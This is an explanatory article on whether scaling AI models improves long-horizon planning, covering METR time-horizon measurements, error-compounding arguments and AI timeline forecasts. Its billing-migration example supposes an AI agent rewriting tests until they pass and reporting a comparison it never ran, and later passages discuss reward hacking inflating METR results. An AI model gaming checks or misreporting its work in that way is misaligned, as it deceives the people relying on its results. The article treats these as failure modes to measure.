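# Will Scaling AI Models Improve Long-Horizon Planning? The Evidence and the Dispute Over AI Timelines

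## What do the forecasters disagree about?

AI systems based on language models are good at answering hard questions in mathematics, science and programming. They are less reliable at long projects that require them to plan, keep track of progress, notice mistakes and change course. Forecasters disagree about whether larger models and more computing power will close that gap soon. This is one reason short-timeline forecasters expect AI that can replace human researchers or most remote workers within a few years, while long-timeline forecasters expect it to take a decade or more.

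Suppose a company asks an AI system to move its billing records from an old database to a new one without changing any invoices, a job that would take a skilled engineer about two weeks. The system has to read the existing code, find every program that depends on the old database, rewrite those programs, copy the records and compare the results. It may plan badly and copy the records before it has found a second program that still writes to the old database. After hours of failed tests, it may lose track of the goal, which was to keep the invoices the same, and rewrite the tests until they pass. It may miss a rounding error on the first day that corrupts all the later work. And it may report that all the records match when it never ran the comparison. Exam questions leave little room for most of these failures, so a model can do very well on exams and still do this job badly.

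### From language model to agent

A language model is a program that calculates which piece of text is likely to come next, using numbers called parameters that are adjusted during training. A large model has hundreds of billions of parameters or more. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model predicts the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents, and an algorithm changes the parameters slightly after each batch to improve the predictions. This gives the model wide knowledge. In reinforcement learning (RL), which comes later, the model tries tasks, such as repairing a faulty program. A grader or an automatic check scores the attempts, and the algorithm adjusts the parameters towards the attempts that scored well. RL can train a model to finish a job, provided that someone has a way to score the job.

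A model's parameters normally stay fixed after training. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper by Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), points out that many current systems learn only during training or from the text in front of them. Such a system can carry what it works out in one job to the next only through notes or other written records. Continual learning would mean lasting improvement from experience after training, the way a person gets better at a job.

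An agent is a model that uses a tool, sees the result, and repeats this loop until it stops. *Vibe Medicine* (2026), a paper on AI in biomedical research, contrasts agents, which choose each action based on what they have just observed, with conventional pipelines, whose designers fix the order of steps in advance. The paper divides the loop into planning, which selects the next subgoal; action, which uses tools to carry out operations; memory, which keeps the relevant context between steps; and reflection, which catches errors and revises the work. In the billing project, the lost goal is largely a failure of memory, and the missed rounding error a failure of reflection.

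### Four things that people call scaling

When people say that scaling will or will not produce reliable agents, they may have any of four changes in mind.

Scaling can mean increasing a model's size, which is its number of parameters, or its training compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it. A company can raise training compute without building a larger model. For a standard design, pretraining takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, a short piece of text. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Training the same model on twice as much text doubles that figure.

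More RL also adds to training compute, but it uses that compute for practice at tasks. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecasting model from the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, co-author Daniel Kokotajlo finds it very plausible that a large increase in RL caused progress on long tasks to speed up after 2024. He expects RL to grow more slowly once it takes up most of training compute, because companies can multiply a small part of their budget much faster than the whole.

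The last meaning of "scaling" is using more test-time compute, which is the computation a model uses while working on a task, for example to write out reasoning before it answers. Test-time compute doesn't change the model's parameters, and a user can buy more of it for a difficult job than for others.

Better algorithms make any single measure of scale harder to interpret, so forecasters often use effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for those improvements. If a new method reaches the same level of ability with half the operations, each operation counts double. This combines hardware and algorithmic progress in one measure, but in its mid-2026 update the AI Futures Project called the notion of training compute as one number that determines capability "increasingly fraught".

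### Planning, execution and executive function

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) defines planning as deciding what steps to take and in what order, and execution as carrying them out. Its example is an agent that books flights. A reasonable plan is to check the times, baggage allowance and airline reviews for every flight, apply any discounts, and choose by cost and travel time. Execution is looking up each item and combining it with the information the agent already has, for each flight. An agent with an excellent plan can still book the wrong flight if it copies one price incorrectly.

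Critics see models' collapse on longer versions of simple puzzles as a sign that the models cannot reason. Sinha and colleagues reply that the models in one well-known experiment followed the correct plan for many steps before making a mistake, which suggests that they failed at execution rather than reasoning. A model that plans badly may need to understand the problem better, whereas one that makes mistakes while following a good plan may need only a lower error rate or a way to recover.

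Executive function is a wider term from psychology for the abilities that keep behaviour directed at a goal, such as planning, holding information in mind, checking for errors and switching approach. The neuropsychologist Muriel Lezak coined the term. Adele Diamond later described three core functions: inhibition (holding back an automatic response), working memory and cognitive flexibility. In Diamond's account, which *Assessment Tools for Executive Function and Adaptive Function Following Brain Pathology* summarises, planning is a higher function that combines those three.

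Rob Dearborn complained in a December 2025 post that language models lack executive function, but the complaint is older. *Capabilities and alignment of LLM cognitive architectures*, an essay from the time of the first experimental agents, compared a bare language model to a person with excellent automatic language processing but no executive function or goal-directed agency. The essay suggested that software around the model could supply these abilities, and predicted that the early, limited attempts would improve. Others doubt that the gap is qualitative. A commenter on the essay *What LLMs lack* preferred the term "cognitive control" for the ability that links planning, agency and the avoidance of false statements, and said models had been getting better at it.

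The term is an analogy, and psychologists have trouble measuring executive function even in people. *No relations between executive functions and dimensional models of psychopathology* notes that scores on the usual tests correlate only weakly with one another, and that it is often unclear which abilities a given test measures. In *Autism Traits Predict Self-reported Executive Functioning Deficits in Everyday Life*, laboratory tests did not correlate with one another, but people's ratings of their own everyday functioning did. One explanation in that literature is that laboratory tests measure the efficiency of particular mental skills, while self-ratings measure success in pursuing goals, which long projects depend on.

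Models can be strong at one ability and weak at another that usually accompanies it in people. In *Strong Memory, Weak Control*, De Langis, Park and colleagues (2026) gave standard psychological tests to six open models with between 7 and 72 billion parameters. The models repeated lists of 50 digits almost perfectly, whereas a person typically manages seven. Larger models also did better on the memory tests overall. But in a card-sorting test whose rule changes without warning, every model scored well below the usual human accuracy of 70 to 80%, even when the instructions spelled out a strategy. In *Deficient executive control in transformer attention*, Patel, Wang and Fan (2026) report a similar weakness on long versions of the Stroop test, which requires naming the colour of a word's ink while ignoring the word itself.

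These results come from older models, including some from 2024 that de Langis and colleagues used, so they are a poor guide to what the best agents of late 2026 can do. They are better evidence that a model's strength in one executive ability is a poor predictor of its strength in others. Burnell and colleagues, who list executive functions among ten faculties for comparing AI with people, expect a system that cannot plan to struggle with long tasks, but they add that researchers have yet to demonstrate such links between faculties and real work. For now, "lacks executive function" describes a pattern of failures, and nobody has measured a single faculty whose absence would explain them.

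### Which event the forecasts are about

Forecasts of "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) are comparable only if they use the term to mean the same thing, and people use it in different ways. Burnell and colleagues trace the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud about systems that rival or surpass the human brain and can do nearly any work that needs human intelligence. They write that people now use it as shorthand for various kinds of highly capable system. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* quotes the AI company Anthropic's demanding description of what it calls powerful AI, a system that would exceed the most capable humans, work alone on tasks of hours, days or weeks, and run as millions of copies. Someone who means this by AGI and someone who means a good all-round assistant could agree on every fact about AI and still give dates many years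 apart.

The wording of a question can shift forecasts by decades. The AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey of AI academics whose median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for machines able to take over every occupation. Beliefs about technology can hardly explain the gap, since a machine that outperforms people at every task could do the tasks that make up any occupation.

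For this reason the AI Futures Project has largely dropped the term and forecasts narrower milestones. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines the Automated Coder (AC) milestone as the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The 2025 model defined an AC more exactly, as an AI that, if brought back to the present and given 5% of the company's computing power, would keep coding work going as fast as human programmers would without any AI.

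The group's earlier milestone, the superhuman coder in AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast*, was much stricter. It required running 30 times as many agents as the company has human research engineers, also on 5% of the computing power, with each agent working on average 30 times as fast as the best engineer. A forecaster who switches from the older milestone to AC can announce an earlier date without changing any belief about AI.

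An AI company also needs people to choose research directions, select experiments and interpret the results, a skill that the AI Futures Project calls research taste. The Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) is the milestone at which an AI can do all of a company's AI research and development, making its human researchers obsolete. To qualify, the AI must meet the standard for AC and match the research taste of the company's top researcher.

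The definition of AC depends on a choice that companies are unlikely to face, since they can keep both their staff and their AI. A reader of the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* asked how anyone would know that AC had arrived, and whether AI might speed up development tenfold or a hundredfold before a company could do without its engineers. The definitions of AC and SAR are still specific enough for two people to find out whether they disagree.

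### Three questions inside the dispute

The disagreement about long tasks and AI timelines contains three questions that a person can answer separately:

1. Does scale improve the ability to complete long tasks?
2. Will the improvement continue far enough to reach the milestone?
3. Is the ability to complete long tasks what still holds AI back?

A forecaster may accept that every increase in compute has helped but expect shortages of chips, energy or investment to end the increases too soon. Another may expect agents to handle ever longer tasks but think that replacing researchers depends on continual learning or research taste.

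Forecasters usually express long-task ability as a time horizon, the length of task that an AI agent is estimated to complete with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human takes. The research group METR publishes the best-known measurements. The doubling time is how long the best measured time horizon takes to double. Time horizons vary greatly with the kind of task and the reliability required. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecasts a 50% time horizon of years to decades by the end of 2026 on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, but one closer to hours or days at 90% reliability.

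Two invented forecasters, Ines and Tomas, show how the questions affect a forecast date. In January 2027, both accept that the best agents have a 50% time horizon of 16 hours, and both assume AC requires a horizon of one working year, about 2,000 hours. That is 125 times as long, or almost exactly seven doublings. Ines thinks growing compute has driven the progress and will keep doubling the horizon every four months. Seven doublings would then take 28 months, so she expects AC in May 2029.

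If Tomas disagrees only about whether the improvement will last, and expects each doubling to take a year, his date is January 2034. He may instead accept her pace but believe that an agent with a one-year horizon still could not learn a company's code as a new employee does. If he allows ten more years for continual learning, his date is 2039. Or he may think that scale contributed little to past progress, which came mainly from a few kinds of improvement to the software around the models, and that engineers have nearly exhausted these. He then has no trend to extend, and his date depends on when someone finds a new method.

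Doubts about scale do not always lead to a later forecast. If Tomas attributes progress to a steady supply of better methods and expects that supply to last, he can keep May 2029. He could even forecast an earlier date than Ines if he thinks agents can divide any coding project into 40-hour pieces. Agents would then not need a one-year horizon, and at her pace they would reach the milestone in five or six months.

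Published models are just as sensitive. The AI Futures Model depends on 33 numbers that its authors choose, one of which controls whether successive doublings of the time horizon become easier or harder. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), changing that one number could move the date of AC from 2028 to 2049. The AI Futures Project acknowledged this problem in its mid-2026 update. It also acknowledged the more basic problem that it is unclear what time horizon corresponds to AC, or whether any finite time horizon does.

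## How long a task can AI systems complete, and how is that measured?

On METR's tests, the best AI agents of November 2026 could complete software tasks that take a skilled person about a working week. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, had a 50% time horizon of about four minutes. This growth is the main evidence that AI systems are getting better at long tasks, and much of the dispute over timelines is about how to interpret METR's chart showing it. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project called the test behind the chart "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

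A time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take a person, not by how long the agent runs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent with a 12-hour horizon may need only a few hours for a task that takes a person 12. An agent that runs unattended for 12 hours may still fail most tasks that take a person one hour.

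### How METR runs the test

METR starts with a collection of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task has written instructions and an automatic check for success. Easy tasks, such as looking up a fact online, take a person a few minutes or less. As an example from the long end of the range, *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks* describes speeding up a Python program with a graphics processor, which takes a specialist about eight hours.

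A long task has to be one connected piece of work. METR would not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one at the same time. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

METR then pays skilled people to do the tasks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) describes the arrangements. Recruits need a degree from a top-100 university or more than three years of relevant experience, and they must pass a qualifying task in their field. They earn $50 to $100 an hour, plus bonuses of $25 to $150 an hour for succeeding and for beating everyone else's time. About four people typically attempt each task. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which limits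 the influence of one very slow attempt. For example, successful attempts of two hours and eight hours give a task length of four hours, whereas the ordinary average would be five.

These times are approximate. The speed bonus tends to shorten them, but the recruits have never seen the code before, and METR thinks they probably take longer than a professional would on the same work in a familiar project. The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR had no valid human time for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead.

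Next, METR connects the model to software that gives it tools and manages its loop of actions. METR adjusts this setup on a small, separate set of tasks, then runs the agent six times on each test task, with limits on time and the amount of text. The automatic check scores each run as a success or a failure. Reviewers then look for reward hacking, passing the check by exploiting a flaw in it instead of doing the task.

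Finally, METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The curve is logistic, meaning that it falls in an S-shape from near 100% on very short tasks to near zero on very long ones:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here t is the human time in minutes and p is the predicted probability of success. The left side is the logarithm of the odds. For example, a probability of 80% is odds of 4 to 1, which gives ln 4, or about 1.39. α is higher for more able agents. Each doubling of the task's length lowers the left side by β, so β sets how fast the odds fall. METR chooses the α and β that best match the agent's record of successes and failures.

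In the formula, the log-odds are zero when the probability of success is 50%, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes. At 80% the log-odds are about 1.39, which makes the 80% horizon 2^((α − 1.39)/β) minutes.

### A small worked fit

Suppose an invented agent attempts ten tasks at each of five lengths, six times each, which makes 60 runs per length.

| Human time | log₂ of the minutes | Successful runs | Probability on the fitted curve |
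|---|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 2 | 57 of 60 | 95% |
| 16 minutes | 4 | 48 of 60 | 81% |
| 64 minutes | 6 | 30 of 60 | 50% |
| 256 minutes (about 4 hours) | 8 | 12 of 60 | 19% |
| 1,024 minutes (about 17 hours) | 10 | 3 of 60 | 5% |

The best fit has α ≈ 4.30 and β ≈ 0.717. Dividing α by β gives about 6, so the 50% horizon is about 2⁶, or 64 minutes. For the 80% horizon, (4.30 − 1.39) / 0.717 is about 4.06, so the horizon is about 2^4.06, or 17 minutes.

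Real agents can have flatter curves. When METR first measured GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported horizons of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists these figures alongside those of earlier models. The two points give α ≈ 4.0 and β ≈ 0.56. On that curve, GPT-5 has about a 66% chance of completing a one-hour task and about a 26% chance of completing an eight-hour one. Its 99% horizon would be about half a minute. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks and a few faulty ones could change the result.

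On tasks as long as its 50% horizon, a model tends to succeed consistently at some and fail consistently at others. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 models. In 83% of cases, a model's repeated runs at a task either all succeeded or all failed, whereas independent runs with the fitted probabilities would have agreed only about 60% of the time. An agent that has failed a task once is therefore likely to fail it again, and a user gains less from retrying than if each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success.

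The logistic curve is used for convenience, and *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applies METR's method to mathematical programming problems, points out that it doesn't describe how a model's reasoning breaks down. The paper also tried exponential decay, in which each extra minute a task takes a human lowers the model's chance of success by the same proportion. The two curves gave similar horizons and ranked the models in nearly the same order, but they disagree more about tasks far from the horizon. For GPT-5, whose 50% horizon is 2 hours 17 minutes, exponential decay predicts about 9% success on eight-hour tasks, a third of what the logistic curve predicts.

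### The results from March 2025 to November 2026

METR reported in its first results, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), that the longest time horizon of any model had doubled about every seven months since 2019. How long a task took human experts strongly predicted whether a model could do it, and models almost always succeeded on the shortest tasks. METR observed that agents often seemed to have the skills for each step but struggled to string many steps together.

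METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, raised the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and relied on estimates for the others.

The new tasks shortened the estimated doubling time for recent models, from 165 days to 131 for those released since the start of 2023 and from 109 days to 89 for those released since the start of 2024. The doubling time over the whole period since 2019 stayed at 196 days, partly because METR kept its old figures for the earliest models. The models were largely the same as before, but the new collection lowered GPT-4's horizon, by 35% for one version and 57% for another, and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the recent trend steeper. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, since it had no rigid rule for selecting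 them.

METR also changed the software it uses to run the agents, but this had a smaller effect. When it ran the old tasks on both systems, two of five models, GPT-4o and o3, did significantly better with the old software.

The table gives some of METR's results on the new tasks. To find the 95% confidence intervals, METR repeats the calculation on many random samples of its tasks and runs, and reports the range that contains 95% of the estimates.

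| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

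METR added Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The model's figure includes a correction from 3 March, when METR fixed a mistake in its regularization, a technique that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme shapes when data are thin. Two days later Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, gave the estimate of about 12 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* and said she did not take the specific number literally. The uncertainty interval spans more than three and a half doublings, or about 16 months of progress at a doubling time of 131 days.

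The interval is so wide because Opus 4.6 could do most of the tasks. The collection had 19 software tasks that METR expected to take a person longer than eight hours. Cotra wrote that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. To find the point where an agent starts to fail, METR needs many tasks that the agent fails, and it had few left. For this reason, its *February 2026 progress report* called for much longer tasks. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart in May, it included a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the existing tasks. A figure of 20 or 40 hours from that collection shows little more than that the agent passed nearly all the tasks.

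METR published its next set of measurements on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update added tasks that METR expects to take people far longer than the earlier ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). It also added open-ended tasks that call for judgement, and models did worse on these. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles about every 3.6 months.

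A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, between the January figures of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. It is also consistent with the result for Opus 4.6. A horizon of 12 hours in February 2026 would reach 40 hours in August at that rate. But the new figures may be no more exact than the old ones, because most of the human times in the new collection are again estimates.

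Other figures for late 2026 are extrapolations. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses an index of general benchmark scores to reconstruct an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models on 1 September. If their success rate fell as gradually with task length as GPT-5's does, their 50% horizon would be about 146 hours, or more than three and a half working weeks. METR's own tests point to about one week, so the reconstruction is probably too high. Naam uses it to argue that such extrapolations are more than a hundred times what OpenAI and Google measure on their employees' real tasks.

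### How far off could the numbers be?

METR's confidence intervals account for random variation in tasks and runs, but not for error in the human time for each task, which may come from two or three people or from a guess. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous writer ErnestScribbler (2026), reanalysed the data with uncertain human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons were much less certain. Random errors in the human times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift every horizon up or down by a factor of 2.3.

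For Opus 4.6, that factor of 2.3 would turn 12 hours into anything from about 5 to 28. The doubling time would barely change, because such an error affects old and new models alike. If METR's recruits were all twice as fast as typical professionals, every task and every horizon would really be twice as long as recorded, and the line on the chart would move up without becoming steeper. A forecaster who only needs the pace of progress can ignore this kind of error, but it could shift the forecast date for reaching a particular horizon by about five months, because a factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings of 131 days each.

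METR's time horizons also depend on how it treats failed human attempts. It averages only the times of successful attempts, so a task that three people fail and a fourth finishes in six hours counts as a six-hour task. When ErnestScribbler took the failures into account, time horizons rose by 28 to 47%, since the tasks the agents solved were harder than METR had recorded.

The people who attempted the hardest tasks may have been more skilled than those who attempted the easy ones, but ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR. If so, their times make long tasks look shorter than they would be for an average professional, and METR is underestimating growth at the top of the range. Estimated task lengths could also distort the doubling time. If the estimates are too high for the longest tasks and about right for the shorter ones, the recent doubling time is too short.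 The November update depends heavily on such estimates, so its doubling time of 3.6 months is less certain than the long-run figure of seven months.

Reward hacking can also inflate a time horizon. For example, if an agent in the billing project rewrote the tests until they passed, an automatic check that relied on those tests would record a success. METR searches the runs for suspicious behaviour with language models, with keywords and by hand, and several reviewers then decide how to score the runs it finds. For version 1.1, METR also removed 15 of the original 170 tasks and revised 53, mostly because the instructions were confusing, the check contained errors or the task was easy to hack.

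Long tasks are the most vulnerable to this problem because they give an agent more chances to find a weakness in the check and give reviewers more to read. They are also scarce, so each mistake has a larger effect. The top of the range depends on 186 runs, six at each of 31 tasks of eight hours or more, so a single task with a flawed check can add six false successes. A faulty check can also fail good work. METR's reviews make a large hidden effect less likely, but the 12-hour and one-week figures depend far more on the quality of the checks than GPT-4's four-minute figure did.

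### Is every doubling the same size?

METR's chart has a logarithmic scale, so a rise from 3 minutes to 30 takes up as much space as a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, and the two look like equal progress. The formula also treats them as equal, because each doubling of human time lowers the logarithm of the odds by the same β whether the task takes minutes or hours.

Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption. They replaced log₂(t) in the formula with a flexible curve, the same for every model, and let the data determine its shape:

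ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β f(log₂ t)

The function f converts human time into difficulty for an AI. Over most of the range, f is close to the straight line that METR's assumption implies, but it is nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes. For the AI models in the data, a task that takes a person 30 minutes is hardly more difficult than one that takes 2 minutes. Moving from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

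To check that their curve was not following noise, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 families of related tasks into five groups and predicted the results in each group from the other four. Both of their models predicted results more accurately than METR-style straight lines on all 12 of their accuracy measures. The second model also allowed for differences in difficulty between tasks of equal length, and for the tendency of repeated runs to agree.

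Most of the improvement came from AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, many from the GPT-4 period. For some of these, the new estimates fell outside METR's confidence intervals. For the strongest models, the new curves nearly match METR's, so the reanalysis leaves the horizons of several hours about the same. It mainly affects how to read the earlier part of the chart, where a rise from 4 to 15 minutes looks like nearly two doublings but made little difference to the chance of success on tasks of any length.

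The growth over time also holds up. Release dates are not used to fit the curves, so the steady exponential trend is not built into the method. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each AI model's general ability, the α in their formula, without converting it into hours. After rescaling, these abilities matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's corrected horizons did. The chart may therefore show the growth in models' ability on this set of tasks better than it shows the exact length of task they can do.

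Longer tasks could bring new irregularities. The human times in the data Nguyen and Fithian used end at about 30 hours, and they see no reason to expect the nearly straight relation to continue beyond that. If difficulty levels off again between one week and one month, a small improvement in the models could move the time horizon across that whole range, about two doublings. If difficulty rises steeply there, the horizon could stall while the models keep improving. Human time may also be the wrong measure for some kinds of work. When METR tried video-understanding tasks, human time poorly predicted which ones an AI could do.

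Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects more generally that AI capability has no scale on which every step is an equal amount of improvement, as every degree Celsius is an equal increase in temperature. Without such a scale, Lewis argues, a person can't say that AI is improving exponentially or hitting a wall. Every available measure is related to capability but distinct from it, and equal gains on a measure can reflect different gains in capability at different points. A small gain on a benchmark could reflect a huge gain in ability, or the reverse.

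On this view, benchmark results can rank models but cannot show how much better one is than another. Lewis concludes that they cannot settle whether progress is speeding up, or what return a company gets from more scale. The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes illustrates the problem, since the horizon increased many times over while task difficulty hardly changed.

Hours of human work are still a real quantity, and a customer does not need a general scale of capability to ask whether an agent is likely to finish a week-long software job. A ranking is also enough to show whether a larger model completes longer tasks than a smaller one of the same design. But whether returns to model size are diminishing or growing depends on the chosen unit. If a model's horizon goes from one hour to two and then to four, the gain is constant when measured in doublings but grows when measured in hours.

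## Do larger models stay on track for longer when the plan is given?

When a test supplies the plan, larger models carry it out correctly for more steps. Models tend to make more mistakes once their record of earlier work contains wrong answers, and size does less to prevent this. The most reliable remedies so far are training models to reason in writing and changing what they see.

### The arithmetic of compounding errors

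Yann LeCun has argued since at least 2023, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist, that language models are bound to fail on long outputs because small errors accumulate. Suppose each token a model writes has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, the errors are independent, and nothing brings the answer back. The chance that an answer of n tokens is still correct is (1 − e)^n, which shrinks exponentially as n grows. PPC Land reports that LeCun called this "not fixable (without a major redesign)" in his slides at a New York University seminar in September 2025. In X posts quoted on the Japanese notes page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, he accepted that training can make e smaller but said it cannot eliminate the problem.

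The same arithmetic applies to larger steps, such as an agent's edits to a program. If each step succeeds with probability p and the agent never repairs an error, t steps all succeed with probability p^t. To find the number of steps H at which the chance of success has fallen to s, set p^H equal to s and take logarithms of both sides:

H ln(p) = ln(s), so H = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Success rate per step | Steps at 50% overall success | Steps at 80% overall success |
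|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

An agent with 99% accuracy per step would complete a 1,000-step project about once in 23,000 attempts, and any accuracy below 100% is too low if the project is long enough. Pessimists can cite this, while optimists can cite the fact that each tenfold cut in the error rate makes the horizon ten times as long.

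Sinha and colleagues used the formula to make the optimistic case for scaling. Doubling a horizon of 69 steps requires raising accuracy from 99% to about 99.5%, and doubling it again requires only 99.75%. A benchmark of single questions would show smaller and smaller gains while the length of task the model can complete kept doubling. The formula doesn't determine whether more scale will keep halving the error rate, so it supports neither side without evidence about p.

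The argument also depends on strong assumptions. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, lists three: the error rate is the same at every position, errors are independent, and the model cannot recover from them. Sawtell-Rickson (2025) reports in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* that LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview with Lex Fridman. Fridman asked whether the process might instead correct itself.

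The ability to recover from errors changes the result most. Miranda suggests comparing LeCun's formula with a model in which an agent moves between two states, on track and off track. Suppose an agent on track has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step, and an agent off track has a 10% chance of getting back. In the long run, the agent is ten times as likely to be on track as off it, which means it is on track about 91% of the time. Without recovery, its chance of being on track would fall towards zero.

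Some mistakes are impossible to undo, such as deleting the only copy of a customer's records. If one mistake in a hundred is irreversible, such mistakes occur in 0.01% of steps, and the original formula applies to them. Half of all attempts would still go about 6,900 steps without one. How far an agent gets then depends as much on how often it can detect and reverse a mistake as on how often it makes one.

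### Do AI agents have a half-life?

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same idea to METR's tests, measuring task length in minutes of human working time instead of steps. He proposed that an agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning that its chance of failing in the next minute's worth of work is the same however much it has already done. In this model, the chance of success falls exponentially with task length, and the 50% time horizon is the agent's half-life. Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

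Ord thought this pattern suggested that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that an agent fails the whole task if it fails any one of them, and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

METR's figures can be used to test whether the hazard rate is constant. If it is, the 80% horizon should be ln(0.8) / ln(0.5), or 0.32, of the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the two horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. GPT-5's were first measured at 25 minutes and 2 hours 17 minutes, a ratio of 0.18. A constant hazard rate would give an 80% horizon of 44 minutes. METR had found in 2025 that 80% horizons were roughly a fifth of 50% horizons across models. For Claude Opus 4.6, Wikipedia's *METR* article gives first measurements of 1 hour 3 minutes and 14 hours 30 minutes, a ratio of 0.07.

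GPT-5's result alone cannot refute the model, because the 95% confidence interval for its 80% horizon, which *tdko's Shortform* gives as 8 to 65 minutes, includes the predicted 44 minutes. Nearly all the ratios miss the prediction in the same direction, which is more persuasive, but they share a weakness. METR (2026) explained in January that the 80% horizon is not a fully independent measurement, because one curve with two parameters produces both horizons. The ratio between them depends only on the slope of that curve.

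A few failures on very easy tasks can flatten the fitted slope. In March, METR (2026) showed this by counting every Opus 4.6 run on tasks shorter than 15 minutes as a success. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, and the 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than 2 hours. The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon rose above 0.2, although the results on longer tasks were unchanged. Fitting other reasonable curves raised recent models' 80% horizons by up to 100%. A doubling would move GPT-5's ratio from 0.18 to 0.36, past Ord's prediction.

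The shape of the whole curve is better evidence, and it persuaded Ord to change his mind. In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted a reanalysis of METR's data that used the Weibull distribution, a standard curve for studying failures over time. Written in terms of the 50% horizon T, it is:

chance of success on a task of length t = 0.5^((t/T)^k)

When k is 1, the formula is Ord's original half-life model. When k is below 1, the hazard rate falls as the task goes on. Every AI model in the reanalysis had a k below 1, mostly around 0.6, and humans had about 0.37. The table applies the formula to three workers with the same 50% horizon.

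| Length of task | Constant hazard (k = 1) | Typical AI agent (k = 0.6) | Human (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the horizon | 84% | 74% | 66% |
| Equal to the horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Four times the horizon | 6% | 20% | 31% |

Agents therefore do better on very long tasks than the half-life model predicts, and worse on short ones. Newer models had lower hazard rates throughout, but Ord reports little change in k over the years. In these data, newer models fail less often, but their hazard rate still falls more slowly during a task than it does for people.

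The estimates of k are noisy, and METR's logistic curve fits about as well as the Weibull curve. But the two curves differ greatly at high reliability. According to Ord, the 99% horizon is a twentieth as long under the Weibull curve as under the logistic curve, and we can't tell from the data which is right.

### Varying difficulty and self-correction

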